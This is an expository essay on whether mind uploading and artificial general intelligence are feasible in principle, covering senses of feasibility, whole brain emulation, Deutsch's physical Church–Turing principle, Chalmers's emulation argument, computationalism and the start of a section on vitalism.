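# Whether Mind Uploading and Artificial General Intelligence Are Feasible in Principle

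## What "feasible in principle" means

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of running a particular person's mind on a computer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether either is feasible, partly because they use the word "feasible" in different senses. One person may call uploading feasible, meaning only that no law of nature forbids it, while another may call it infeasible, meaning that no laboratory could attempt it this century. Both claims can be true, so the two people may agree on all the facts.

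### What would count as success

The usual proposal for uploading relies on whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning a brain's structure in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes several methods. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn the behaviour of one neuron and then replace it, until no neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain intact, and reconstructive uploading would work from records of the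 person.

A brain can be described by its state $x(t)$ at time $t$, a rule $f$ that turns that state and the incoming signals $I$ into the next state, $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and a rule $g$ that turns the state into output, $O(t) = g(x(t))$. Another system, with state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve "emulation" for the case where $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ under a one-to-one mapping between the two systems' states. Probably no model of a brain could meet this standard strictly, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system a tiny initial difference grows until the two runs diverge. They therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise,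 so that the emulation does something the original might equally well have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the author's style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either draw on the stored memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than its author's brain. This makes reconstructive uploading look unpromising, at least when the records are as thin as a diary.

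How good would an emulation have to be? Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible targets in a ladder. At the bottom are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them, none of which is yet an emulation. Next comes a model that produces the basic activity of a brain, such as sleeping and waking states, and then one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. Above that is individual brain emulation: the model's activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and it keeps most of the original's memories and skills. (With an emulated pet, somebody who knew the animal should be able to recognise it.)

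Whole brain emulation, as an engineering project, succeeds at that point, but mind uploading must also meet the three targets at the top of the ladder. The social target is that people who know the person cannot tell the emulation's answers from the original's. The experience target is that the emulation has subjective states of the same kind as the original would have had. The identity target is that the emulation is a continuation of the person, so that somebody about to undergo the procedure could reasonably care about its future as their own. Sandberg and Bostrom list these targets but leave them aside as poorly understood, and Zanichelli and colleagues likewise do not take up consciousness or the preservation of personality. A person deciding whether to upload could hardly leave them aside. Chalmers divides the question "will I survive?" into whether the upload would be conscious and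 whether it would be me, and a perfect success in the laboratory could leave both questions open.

AGI has a much plainer test, which is performance. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and proposes measuring them with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport describes the goal as one system that can do most or all of the tasks of today's specialised programs in a coordinated way. He adds that such a system need not copy a brain to get within the range of human ability. Neither account mentions experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026), a report on machine consciousness led from Google DeepMind, treats consciousness and intelligence as separate in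 principle, although it also finds that many proposed signs of consciousness overlap with what general intelligence needs.

Critics object that "human-level" has no fixed meaning. People differ, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way of adding up abilities and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that human cognition is general at all, and also objects that "cognitive tasks" leaves out physical ones such as walking. These objections matter when judging whether a particular machine has reached human level, since changing the list of tasks can change the verdict. They matter much less to whether such a machine is feasible in principle, because if no law prevents a machine from doing any cognitive task that any person can do, the choice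 of list makes no difference.

An emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning would itself be an AGI, so if such an emulation is feasible, AGI is feasible in the same sense. The converse does not hold, because a machine could do everything a well-educated adult can do without being a copy of any person.

### Four senses of "feasible"

| Sense | What it means | What would show that a thing lacks it |
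|---|---|---|
| In-principle feasibility | No law of logic, mathematics or physics rules the thing out, whatever it would cost | A proof of impossibility, or a conflict with an established physical law |
| Tractability | Someone could do it with amounts of time, matter and energy that are physically available | A demonstration that every method needs more than there is |
| Technical feasibility | Known science is enough to specify a route, even if the tools or the money do not yet exist | A necessary step for which nobody knows a method |
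| Near-term feasibility | Someone could do it with present resources, or with those expected within a stated number of years | A necessary step that those resources will not cover |

The four senses are nested, so whatever is feasible in the near term is also technically feasible, whatever is technically feasible is tractable, and whatever is tractable is feasible in principle. It follows that something impossible in principle is infeasible in the three narrower senses too. Physics rules out a perpetual motion machine, for example, so nobody needs to estimate what one would cost. But something can be feasible in principle and still be intractable or far beyond present means.

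This nesting depends on two conditions. First, a "route" must be one that somebody could finish with the time, matter and energy available; otherwise a procedure that outlasted the universe would count as technically feasible without being tractable. Second, the two narrowest senses must be tied to a date, because a forecast of AGI within ten years implies only that science will contain the route by then, even if it doesn't today.

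People break the rule in both directions. Pessimists tend to move from "nobody knows how" to "nobody could". Rapaport calls the claim that no currently known method will work the "Epistemic Cannot", and the claim that no possible method will work the "Logical Cannot". The first is no evidence for the second without a further argument that the known methods are the only possible ones. He observes that before Newton and Leibniz invented the calculus, a physicist might have reasoned in the same way that planetary motion was beyond mathematics.

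Optimists make the opposite mistake of treating what is possible in principle as feasible in practice, and the standard argument for emulation can lead to it. According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute any function that a physical process can compute. If brain activity amounts to computing a function, then a computer could compute that function too. Sandberg and Bostrom take this as the basis for brain emulation but add that, even if true, it does not show the computation to be feasible. The thesis concerns only the widest sense of feasibility and has no bearing on how long the machine would take. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum draws a similar distinction in *Everything and more* (2022). He attributes the "in-principle feasibility" of emulation to computationalism, a theory of mind, and its apparent feasibility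 in practice to the mapping of neural connections. He doubts that either supports as much as enthusiasts suppose.

### Perfect chess

Chess shows how much the first two senses can differ. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport 2022) uses it as an analogy for AI as a whole. The method for playing perfectly is easy to describe. You draw a tree of every possible game, with a branch for each legal move, and label every final position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. You then work backwards, giving each position the label of the best result available to the player whose turn it is. When you reach the opening position, its label is the result of the game if neither side errs. You can also use the labels to find a best move in any other position. For noughts and crosses, the whole tree fits on a sheet of paper.

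The full game tree for chess is too large to write out. If each position has about thirty legal moves and a game lasts forty moves a side, there are $30^{80}$ lines of play, or roughly $10^{118}$, while common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around $10^{80}$. Perfect chess is still feasible in principle, because an algorithm for it exists. Rapaport concludes that no computer will ever play perfectly, which goes slightly further than the arithmetic allows. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and a cleverer search could skip many branches, so the size of the tree rules out exhaustive search but not every conceivable method.

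Computers use heuristics to play chess better than any human. Rapaport defines a heuristic for a problem as an algorithm for a different but related problem, whose solution is good enough for the original one. A chess program solves such a related problem when it looks some way ahead and scores the positions it finds there. So does software that plans a delivery route without checking every possible order of stops.

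The implications for AGI are fairly encouraging. Rapaport allows that human cognition might be computable in theory but too complex for anyone to build in full, and that an approximation might be the best we can do. But AGI only has to match human performance, which is imperfect, so the intractability of perfect performance is no obstacle if humans fall well short of it too.

Emulation has a stricter standard, because the result must be accurate enough to count as one particular brain rather than another. Its counterpart to searching the full game tree is simulating every particle in a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that such a simulation would plausibly meet most of the targets on their ladder, even if thought depended on quantum effects. They also warn that the computing power it needs may be fundamentally out of reach, and that quantum limits on scanning might stop the project before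 limits on computing did. The practical hope for emulation therefore depends on scale separation, meaning that there is some level of detail, coarser than particles, below which a model can ignore what happens without losing what matters. Whether the brain has such a level depends on facts about brains that no general theorem about computers can settle.

### Possible, or not known to be impossible

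Something is feasible in principle if no law of nature rules it out. Knowing that no such law exists is different from not knowing of one.

The surest evidence that something is possible is an existing example. *A Definition of AGI* notes that human beings are the only existing example of general intelligence. Unless minds depend on something non-physical, humans prove that matter can have general intelligence, but not that a digital computer running a program can. To prove that, one would write the program, run it and compare its behaviour with that of people.

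Proving impossibility takes a different kind of argument, and the halting problem is the classic example. Suppose a program H could correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether that program would eventually stop. Then somebody could write a second program that takes a program's text and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. The second program runs for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When the second program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong. H therefore cannot exist, however fast the hardware or large the budget.

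Rapaport's case for AI is that no argument of that sort about thinking has won general acceptance. He claims there is "currently no known logical or mathematical reason" to expect AI to fail. He does not address physical obstacles, so even if his argument succeeds completely, it covers only part of what "in principle" includes. He recommends accepting AI's eventual success as a working hypothesis for now, without claiming that anybody has established it.

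The lack of a proof that cognition is non-computable is some evidence that it is computable, since able people have looked for one. But Rapaport himself gives a reason to consider this evidence weaker. A mathematical proof needs a mathematically exact subject, and "cognition" is an informal notion. If nobody can state exactly what cognition is, nobody can prove it non-computable, so we should expect no proof whether or not thinking is computable. The lack of a proof is stronger evidence about particular abilities that have been defined exactly, such as proving theorems in a stated system.

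The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden sounds bolder, but her reasons support a more modest claim. In a 2018 book, which Rapaport quotes, she wrote that there is "no obstacle in principle" to human-level AI, except possibly for conscious experience. In an Oxford University Press interview, *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016), she said that there is nothing magical about the mind or brain, and that it works by scientific principles, still largely unknown, which "could conceivably be simulated in computers". Asked whether AI could surpass human intelligence, she answered "In principle, probably." This is a good reason to expect no obstacle, but it doesn't prove that none exists, because nobody has shown that every lawful process is computable. She made no claim either way about conscious experience because, she said, nobody understands what it is.

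In the same interview Boden said that AI probably would not equal human intelligence in practice, because the project was too difficult and too expensive. In her lecture *Human-level AI*, she again judged that AGI was not on the horizon and might never arrive. This is consistent with her answer about principle, since something can be feasible in principle but not in practice. Unlike that answer, her answer about practice could change over time. It also relied on the premise, which now looks doubtful, that nobody could build human-level AI without a full theory of how the human mind works. Machine learning produces systems that their own programmers do not fully understand. Emulation, if it worked, would not require a full theory of the mind either. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that one could copy a brain from its parts and the local rules by which they interact, without a theory of how the whole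 produces intelligence.

### Three views about minds

Claims about what is possible in principle usually depend on a view about what minds are. Physicalism is the view that physical facts determine everything about a mind, so that two people alike in every physical respect could not differ mentally. Functionalism is the view that mental states are what they are because of what they do. Pain, for instance, would be any state that results from injury and leads to wincing and avoidance, in any material that can support such a state. Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so that the right computation is enough for a mind.

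Physicalism, functionalism and computationalism are each stronger than the one before only if further premises are added. Functionalism does not imply physicalism, because if souls existed and played the right roles, a functionalist would have to grant them mental states. The implication requires the premise that only physical things play those roles. Computationalism does not imply functionalism about the whole mind either, since somebody might hold that reasoning is computation and that pain is something else. That implication requires the premises that every mental state, including experience, is a matter of computation, and that a computation is the same whatever machine carries it out.

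Going up the ladder also requires further premises. A physicalist may think that the material matters. The biological theorists whom Chalmers describes hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, and physicalism does not rule this out. To reach functionalism, a physicalist must add that organisation is what counts. This brings in substrate independence, the claim that the same mind could run on different materials if the organisation were preserved. To reach computationalism, a functionalist must add that a computation can have the relevant organisation. This is a substantive premise, because computation is only one of five levels at which, according to Chandaria and colleagues, the functions that matter for consciousness might lie. Others involve the physical causal structure of the system, the living organism, or the organism together with its surroundings. Somebody who thinks experience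 depends on the organisation of a living body can be a functionalist and still deny that a program could have experience.

AGI depends less on these views than mind uploading does, and needs none of them in full. Rapaport distinguishes between cognition being computable, meaning that some program could produce the same results, and its being computed, meaning that the brain gets those results by running something like a program. Matching human performance requires only that cognition be computable, which could be true even if the brain is not a computer. Emulating a person's outward behaviour requires little more. Sandberg and Bostrom find no strong metaphysical assumption in it, though whatever in the brain affects behaviour must be computable. For an emulation to have the original's experiences as well, different materials must be able to support the same mental states. Sandberg and Bostrom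 call physicalism convenient but not necessary, because on some non-physicalist theories a working emulation would also have a mind.

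## The case that minds are machines

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Thomas Hobbes speculated in the seventeenth century that thinking breaks down into simple operations that a suitably organised mechanism could perform. Hobbes had no exact account of what such a mechanism could and could not do, but Alan Turing provided one in 1936.

### From Turing to Putnam

Turing began with a person calculating by rule with pencil and paper. His machine has a tape divided into cells, a scanner that can be in any of finitely many internal states, and a table of instructions. The symbol under the scanner and the scanner's current state together determine what it writes or erases, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing argued that some machine of this kind can replicate any step-by-step procedure on symbols that a human could follow. This claim is called the Church–Turing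 thesis, after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church. Almost everyone who has considered Turing's argument since has accepted it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. Turing also proved that a single universal machine can mimic any other, given a coded copy of that machine's instructions. An ordinary computer can do the same within the limits of its memory.

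In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts applied this kind of thinking to the brain. They started from the "all-or-none" character of nervous activity (quoted in The Information Philosopher, *Computational Models of Cognitive Science and Mind*). A neuron either fires or does not, much as a statement is either true or false, so a network of neurons behaves like a logical formula. A neuron that fires only when both of its inputs fire, for example, computes "and". According to Piccinini (2004), McCulloch and Pitts proved no results about what their networks could compute and recognised that the networks were weaker than Turing machines, although later writers often credit them with proving that such networks can compute anything a digital computer can. They did contribute an influential hypothesis about what brain tissue does.

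Turing's second contribution was a test he proposed in 1950. He thought the question "Could a computer think?" was hopelessly vague, and suggested asking instead whether a questioner could tell an unseen computer from an unseen person. The test gave the field a behavioural standard of success, though many philosophers have thought it too easy to meet.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave artificial intelligence its name, conjectured that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. It also predicted that a carefully selected group working together for a summer would make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including language use and forming concepts. Because the conjecture set no deadline, slow progress after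 1956 counted against the prediction but not the conjecture. On tractability, the proposal noted that one can solve any well-defined problem by trying every possible answer, but that this is inefficient, and that nobody yet had a proper theory of how large a calculation needs to be.

Hilary Putnam brought the computational view into philosophy in 1967. Behaviourists identified mental states with dispositions to behave, and identity theorists identified them with particular states of the brain. Putnam objected to the identity theory because a creature with a very different physical makeup, such as a silicon-based Martian, could surely be in pain. He proposed that a mental state is a state of a probabilistic automaton, which is like a Turing machine except that each possible next state has a certain probability. A state is pain because of its place in the machine's table, which specifies what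 brings the state about, what it leads to and how it combines with other states. This form of functionalism gave computationalists a reason to think that the material of a mind does not matter.

### The argument from physics

None of this shows that a computer could simulate a brain. Turing's thesis concerns procedures that a person can follow by rule, and nobody has shown that neurons follow such a procedure. Chandaria and colleagues use the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's term "Church–Turing fallacy" for inferring directly from the thesis that the mind is a computational system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* likewise warns that recent philosophy of mind often misunderstands the thesis. Pigliucci (2013) quotes Jack Copeland, who wrote that entry, as saying that the thesis does not entail that a Turing machine can simulate the brain.

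The argument needs a premise about physics. The Dartmouth proposal had simply asserted one: if a machine can do a job, somebody can program a computer to simulate the machine. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned it into an exact principle, which allows the following argument:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer that operates by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system.
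3. Therefore a universal computer can perfectly simulate the brain.

In Deutsch's sense, a computer perfectly simulates a system if no experiment that prepares the inputs and measures the outputs could distinguish the computer from the system, even statistically. A computer operates by "finite means" if, at each step, only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change can be stated finitely.

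Turing's machine fails to satisfy the principle if classical physics is true. A classical object can occupy any of a continuum of positions, whereas the possible inputs to a Turing machine can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are more positions than inputs, so the machine can only approximate the object. Deutsch therefore described the universal quantum computer and argued that it can perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite number of distinguishable states.

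Is the brain such a system? Deutsch cites a result from the thermodynamics of black holes, on which a system inside a surface of area $A$ has at most

$$N(A) = \exp\left(\frac{Ac^3}{4\hbar G}\right)$$

distinguishable states, where $c$ is the speed of light, $\hbar$ the reduced Planck constant and $G$ the gravitational constant. A sphere ten centimetres in radius is large enough to hold a brain and has an area of about 0.126 square metres. The formula then gives roughly $e^{10^{68}}$ states. That is finite, which is all the argument needs. But merely to write down which of those states the system was in would take about $10^{68}$ binary digits, and the Earth contains only around $10^{50}$ atoms. A real brain is nothing like a black hole and would come nowhere near this ceiling. Still, the size of the number shows how little finiteness implies about what anyone could build.

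Emulating a brain may not require a quantum computer. Deutsch shows that a quantum computer is faster than a Turing machine at some tasks but computes no function of whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot. An emulation also doesn't have to be perfect, since errors smaller than the brain's own noise are harmless. Chandaria and colleagues therefore state a weaker form of the physical thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy. If this is true of the brain, an ordinary digital computer is enough to emulate it.

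Deutsch insists that his principle is an empirical claim with the same standing as the third law of thermodynamics, under which no finite process can cool a system to absolute zero. No single measurement could refute either of them, but a well-tested physical theory that contradicted one would. He sees nothing paradoxical in a theory that allowed some device to determine which programs eventually stop, although no Turing machine can do this. He writes that whether nature obeys the principle "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better, though what they already know seems to support it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a lively debate on whether all physical computation is equivalent to Turing's. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject the principle's application to the brain, arguing that nobody can write an adequate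 mathematical model of such a complex system.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is a reasonable bet given known physics. Like the physical thesis in general, the argument concerns only feasibility in principle, not how anyone would find the right program.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

An argument from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, looks similar and aims at much more:

1. The human brain is a machine.
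2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Each term has a stipulated meaning. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. A machine is a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, so the heart and the liver are machines. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. "Before long" means within centuries.

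The second premise introduces "before long", which turns a claim about what is possible in principle into a forecast. Chalmers gives two reasons for this premise. The first is that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and that we could emulate any machine by simulating its microphysics. This is essentially the argument from physics again, and it supports the premise only without "before long", since nobody expects to simulate a brain particle by particle within centuries. The second reason is that science keeps improving our understanding of biological machines and our capacity to simulate them, with no apparent limit. This does bear on dates, but it is an extrapolation, and it depends on some level of description coarser than particles being good enough.

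Without the two words, the conclusion would be that human-level AI is possible in principle. Including them lets somebody accept everything Deutsch says about physics and still reject the argument, on the grounds that brains are too complicated to emulate by 2400. Chalmers himself treated possibility and timing as separate questions. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put its probability before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

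What counts as a defeater is also unclear. Chalmers notes in a footnote that a shortage of resources could be either an unfavourable circumstance, and so a defeater, or a sign that we never had the capacity. If an emulation needed more energy than humanity could ever collect, the argument's conclusion would still hold on the first reading, because there would be AI absent the shortage, but premise 2 would be false on the second. The argument bears on tractability only if the second reading is right.

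Opponents have attacked each premise. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more than machines. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought, and John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are all mistaken, but his main reply here is that his conclusion can survive even if they are right. He says an AI need not be a classical computer. If the brain relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes, as Penrose holds, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes. Chalmers answers Searle and Block by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behaviour only.

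Both replies defend the feasibility of AGI but not of uploading. A device that exploits exotic physics is an artificial intelligence, but it isn't a program that could run on a digital computer. Defining intelligence as behaviour doesn't show that someone who uploaded would still be conscious. The objection Chalmers takes most seriously is a strong form of dualism, on which something non-physical affects the brain and cannot be emulated or created artificially. He finds little evidence for it but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

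He also offers an argument that doesn't involve copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A critic could reply that evolution was extraordinarily lucky or needed a history too complex to repeat. The argument supports only AGI, not mind uploading, because repeating evolution would not reproduce a particular person's mind.

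### Simulating a brain and having a mind

"The mind is a machine" can mean at least three things: that a computer can simulate the brain, that the brain is itself a computer, or that the right computation is enough for a mind. People regularly argue for one of these claims and conclude another.

After IBM researchers announced a "cat-scale" brain simulation, Ari Schulman argued in The New Atlantis that all research on AI and brain emulation assumes the mind is a computer. If so, he argued, researchers must discover the mind's program, the instruction set in which it is written, the hardware that runs it and which physical properties of the brain make no difference, and they were nowhere near doing so. The physicist Mark Gubrud replied in the comments that a jet engine is not a Turing machine either, yet a computer can simulate one. Schulman answered that anything a computer can correctly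 simulate must be a computable function, so some Turing machine must represent it. He was right, but this is also true of the jet engine. Gubrud was making the same point as Rapaport, that the brain can be computable without running a program. To emulate a brain, researchers would still need to know which of its physical properties they can leave out, whether or not it is a computer.

The second claim is more modest than critics often suppose. In the computational theory, reasoning, deciding and similar processes are literally computations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the theory, computationalists usually call the mind a "computing system" and avoid the word "computer", which suggests a programmable, general-purpose machine. Most Turing machines are not programmable. No one thinks that the brain has an infinite tape or carries out one instruction at a time, and a computationalist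 can allow many processes to run at once, with chance playing a part in each.

On the third claim, Searle (2002) thinks it obvious that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain under some description, and equally obvious that running a program is not enough for a mind. His reason is that he could follow the steps of a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of it. The two judgements are consistent, whether or not the second is right, so an argument that establishes only that brains are computable does not refute the second.

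*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) tries to specify what, beyond simulating a brain, would be enough to make a machine conscious. A program simulates a brain relative to an observer's scheme for matching states of the program to states of the brain. A machine may also *realise* the brain's organisation, which depends on the causes and effects inside the machine and not on any observer. One machine can do both. The paper then proves a conditional theorem: if a machine realises the brain's organisation, and if consciousness is grounded in organisation of that kind, the machine is conscious. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the two conditions, and the paper does not claim to have established the second. An opponent who objects that the machine is only a simulation must therefore either deny that consciousness is grounded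 in such organisation or name a part of it that the machine lacks.

Chandaria and colleagues break the view down differently. They argue that computational functionalism rests on three claims that one can dispute separately, and this division fits the senses of "feasible" quite closely.

*In-principle computability* is the claim that the brain's relevant dynamics are computable at all. It applies the physical thesis to the brain and concerns feasibility in principle.

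*Tractable computability* is the claim that hardware which could physically exist can run the simulation. It could fail even if the first claim holds. The computing resources needed to simulate a quantum system on a classical computer grow exponentially with the number of particles. A full description of 300 two-state particles takes up to $2^{300}$ numbers, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thought depended in detail on large quantum states, a classical computer could emulate it in principle but not in practice, though a quantum computer might still be able to.

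*Functional preservation* is the claim that the simulation keeps whatever organisation mental states depend on. It does not correspond to any sense of "feasible", because it concerns what a successful simulation would amount to. Biological theorists of consciousness can accept the first two claims and deny this one.

An emulation that merely behaves like a person needs the first two, at least for whatever affects behaviour, while uploading a mind needs all three. Including tractability in a theory of what minds are is slightly odd, since thinking could be computation even if no machine we could build were able to run it. But the three are well chosen as a list of what must hold before anyone can put a mind on a computer.

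### What the 2008 roadmap assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom listed the assumptions on which brain emulation depends, grouping them as philosophical, computational and neuroscientific. They were following a rule from the writer Nick Szabo, who asks designers of speculative technologies to identify every untested assumption, along with experiments that would test it. The table sorts the same assumptions by the sense of "feasible" that each concerns.

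| Assumption | What it says | Sense of "feasible" |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A Turing machine can compute brain activity, or whatever it cannot compute has no relevant effect on behaviour | In-principle |
| Multiple realisability | Different physical states can produce the same mental state | In-principle, for uploading a conscious mind only |
| Physicalism | Everything about a mind depends on physical facts | None directly; convenient but not necessary |
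| Scale separation | A level of detail coarser than atoms is enough | Tractability |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that someone could practically build can run the model | Tractability, and partly technical |
| Brain-centredness | Accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some of the body, but not the whole body | Tractability and technical |
| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the smallest modelled parts well enough to simulate them accurately | Technical |
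| Non-organicism | Knowledge of the parts and their interactions is enough, without a theory of the whole | Technical |

Scale separation is the hardest assumption to classify. Sandberg and Bostrom write that a proof that the brain has no scale separation would show that emulation is infeasible. But they also think that simulating every particle would plausibly work, so they must mean infeasible in practice. Component tractability, despite its name, concerns scientific understanding, so a shortage of computing power would not make it false.

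Only a failure of computability could therefore rule out behavioural emulation in principle. The assumptions don't specify when emulation would become possible. The roadmap estimates that separately, by calculating the earliest year in which a given budget would buy enough computing power for a given level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom add that attempts at emulation would test many of the assumptions. If a faithful model built from accurate brain data still behaved wrongly in some major way, that would be evidence that at least one assumption was false. It might take much more work to find out which.

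### Is computationalism merely assumed?

One complaint about the literature on uploading is that its enthusiasts argue at length for physicalism and then assume computationalism without arguing for it. They argue that there are no souls and that the mind depends on the brain, and conclude that a person is a computation that any suitable hardware could continue. But a physicalist could just as well say that a person is the whole physical thing, with its chemistry and quantum randomness, and that a computational model is a heavily compressed description of it.

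This objection is logically correct, but its force depends on which of the three claims is in dispute. The claim that a computer can simulate the brain doesn't require computationalism. It follows from physicalism and the physical Church–Turing thesis, and Deutsch at least offers reasons for that thesis. An argument for AGI through brain emulation needs only the claim that a computer can simulate the brain.

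Philosophers have argued for the claim that thinking is computation, not merely assumed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists making this argument among the computationalist's tasks and describes a well-known attempt. In 1972, Jerry Fodor and Ned Block pointed out that Putnam's version of computationalism could not explain two facts about thought. People can think indefinitely many different things, while Putnam's automaton has only finitely many states. And anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which would be a coincidence if the two thoughts were unrelated states of a machine. Fodor proposed that the mind computes over symbols that combine like words in a sentence. A finite stock of symbols can then produce endless thoughts, and the same three symbols make up both thoughts about John and Mary. This is an inference to the best explanation,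 and rival theories may explain the facts as well.

Fodor's argument covers beliefs and reasoning, but it does not obviously apply to pain or the taste of coffee. *The Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo and Piccinini, 2023) includes whether all aspects of all minds are computational among the questions the theory must answer. The main argument about experience comes from Chalmers, who considers the gradual replacement of neurons by artificial parts and concludes that consciousness depends only on a system's causal organisation. For that argument he assumes that a computer could duplicate this organisation, which he acknowledges is a substantive claim. The complaint is therefore strongest about experience, where uploading most needs support, because physicalism does not itself show that the right computation would be enough for experience, although other arguments aim to.

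### Does everything count as a machine?

We learn little about minds by calling them machines if a machine is any system of law-governed parts, since a rock is then a machine too. The economist Bryan Caplan made a version of this objection on Econlib (2012) against his colleague Robin Hanson, who had written that the mind is "literally" a signal processing system and that engineers could therefore reproduce its functions in other hardware. Caplan argued that Hanson used "signal processor" so broadly that it included rocks, since a rock "processes" signals about the mass of other objects by moving or staying put. On Caplan's account, Hanson defined a term so that it covered everything, noted that the mind fell under it, and claimed to have learned something. Caplan concluded that a person could upload a mind only in the trivial sense in which a person could upload a rock.

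Caplan's readers gave two incompatible replies. Some denied that rocks are signal processors. One of them, Lawrence D'Anna, pointed out that in engineering a signal processor takes in a signal without much disturbing its source and can drive whatever receives its output, which rocks cannot do. Others agreed that rocks are signal processors and added that geologists routinely simulate rocks on computers.

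Each reply works for a different claim. If the claim is that a computer can simulate the brain, it doesn't matter that the same reasoning applies to other objects. Deutsch's principle is meant to cover even rocks, and it still has content, because a physical theory could turn out to contradict it. The breadth of Chalmers's first premise is harmless too. The premise is only that the brain obeys laws, as the liver does, and the argument's more substantial claims are in its other premises.

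The claim that computation is enough for a mind cannot rest on a broad sense of "machine", because simulating a machine in that sense does not always reproduce what it does. A simulated liver, for example, cleans no blood. Chalmers notes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, whereas a simulated computer really is a computer. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of, while being a computer depends on how its parts are organised. To show that a simulated mind would be a mind, one has to show that being a mind also depends on organisation.

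Philosophers of computation call this problem the triviality challenge. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with walls and buckets of water, which also compute on a loose enough definition. One response is that a system computes only if it manipulates representations, or states that stand for something. This excludes the bucket, but it also makes computationalism riskier, because a brain without representations would not compute either. A reader of Caplan's post cited another of Piccinini's proposals, on which a computer is a device that manipulates strings of symbols. That excludes rocks, but there is a serious question about whether neurons manipulate strings of symbols.

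Hanson's claim holds up if it is read more narrowly than Caplan read it. Hanson held that processing signals is what brains are *for*, which nobody would say of a rock, and that this function explains the mixture of features that minds have. Another reader, Stephen Diamond, pointed out a weakness in the narrower claim. An engineer designing a signal processor keeps the signals separate from the accidents of the hardware, so that another device can take over the job. Evolution works by small changes to whatever is already there, and there was no reason for this process to keep the two separate. If brain signals are thoroughly entangled with the chemistry that carries them, an emulation might have to include most of that chemistry, even if Hanson is right about what the brain is for.

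## The vitalist objection

Vitalism is the doctrine that living things depend on a principle or force that is not physical or chemical. Biologists gave it up during the twentieth century, but it still comes up in arguments about machine minds. Someone who doubts that a machine could think may hold that thought needs something no arrangement of mindless parts provides, much as vitalists held that life needs something more than chemistry. Defenders of machine minds reply that the vitalists were wrong.

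### What vitalists held

Bechtel and Richardson (1998), in *Vitalism*, describe the modern doctrine as a reaction to Descartes, who thought that animals and human bodies were machines. The French anatomist Xavier Bichat (1771–1802) sorted the body into twenty-one kinds of tissue and explained their behaviour by two "vital properties", sensibility and contractility. Living matter maintains itself despite physical and chemical processes that would destroy it, so Bichat concluded that those processes could not explain it. He considered the vital properties as basic as gravity and believed that God had given them to some matter.

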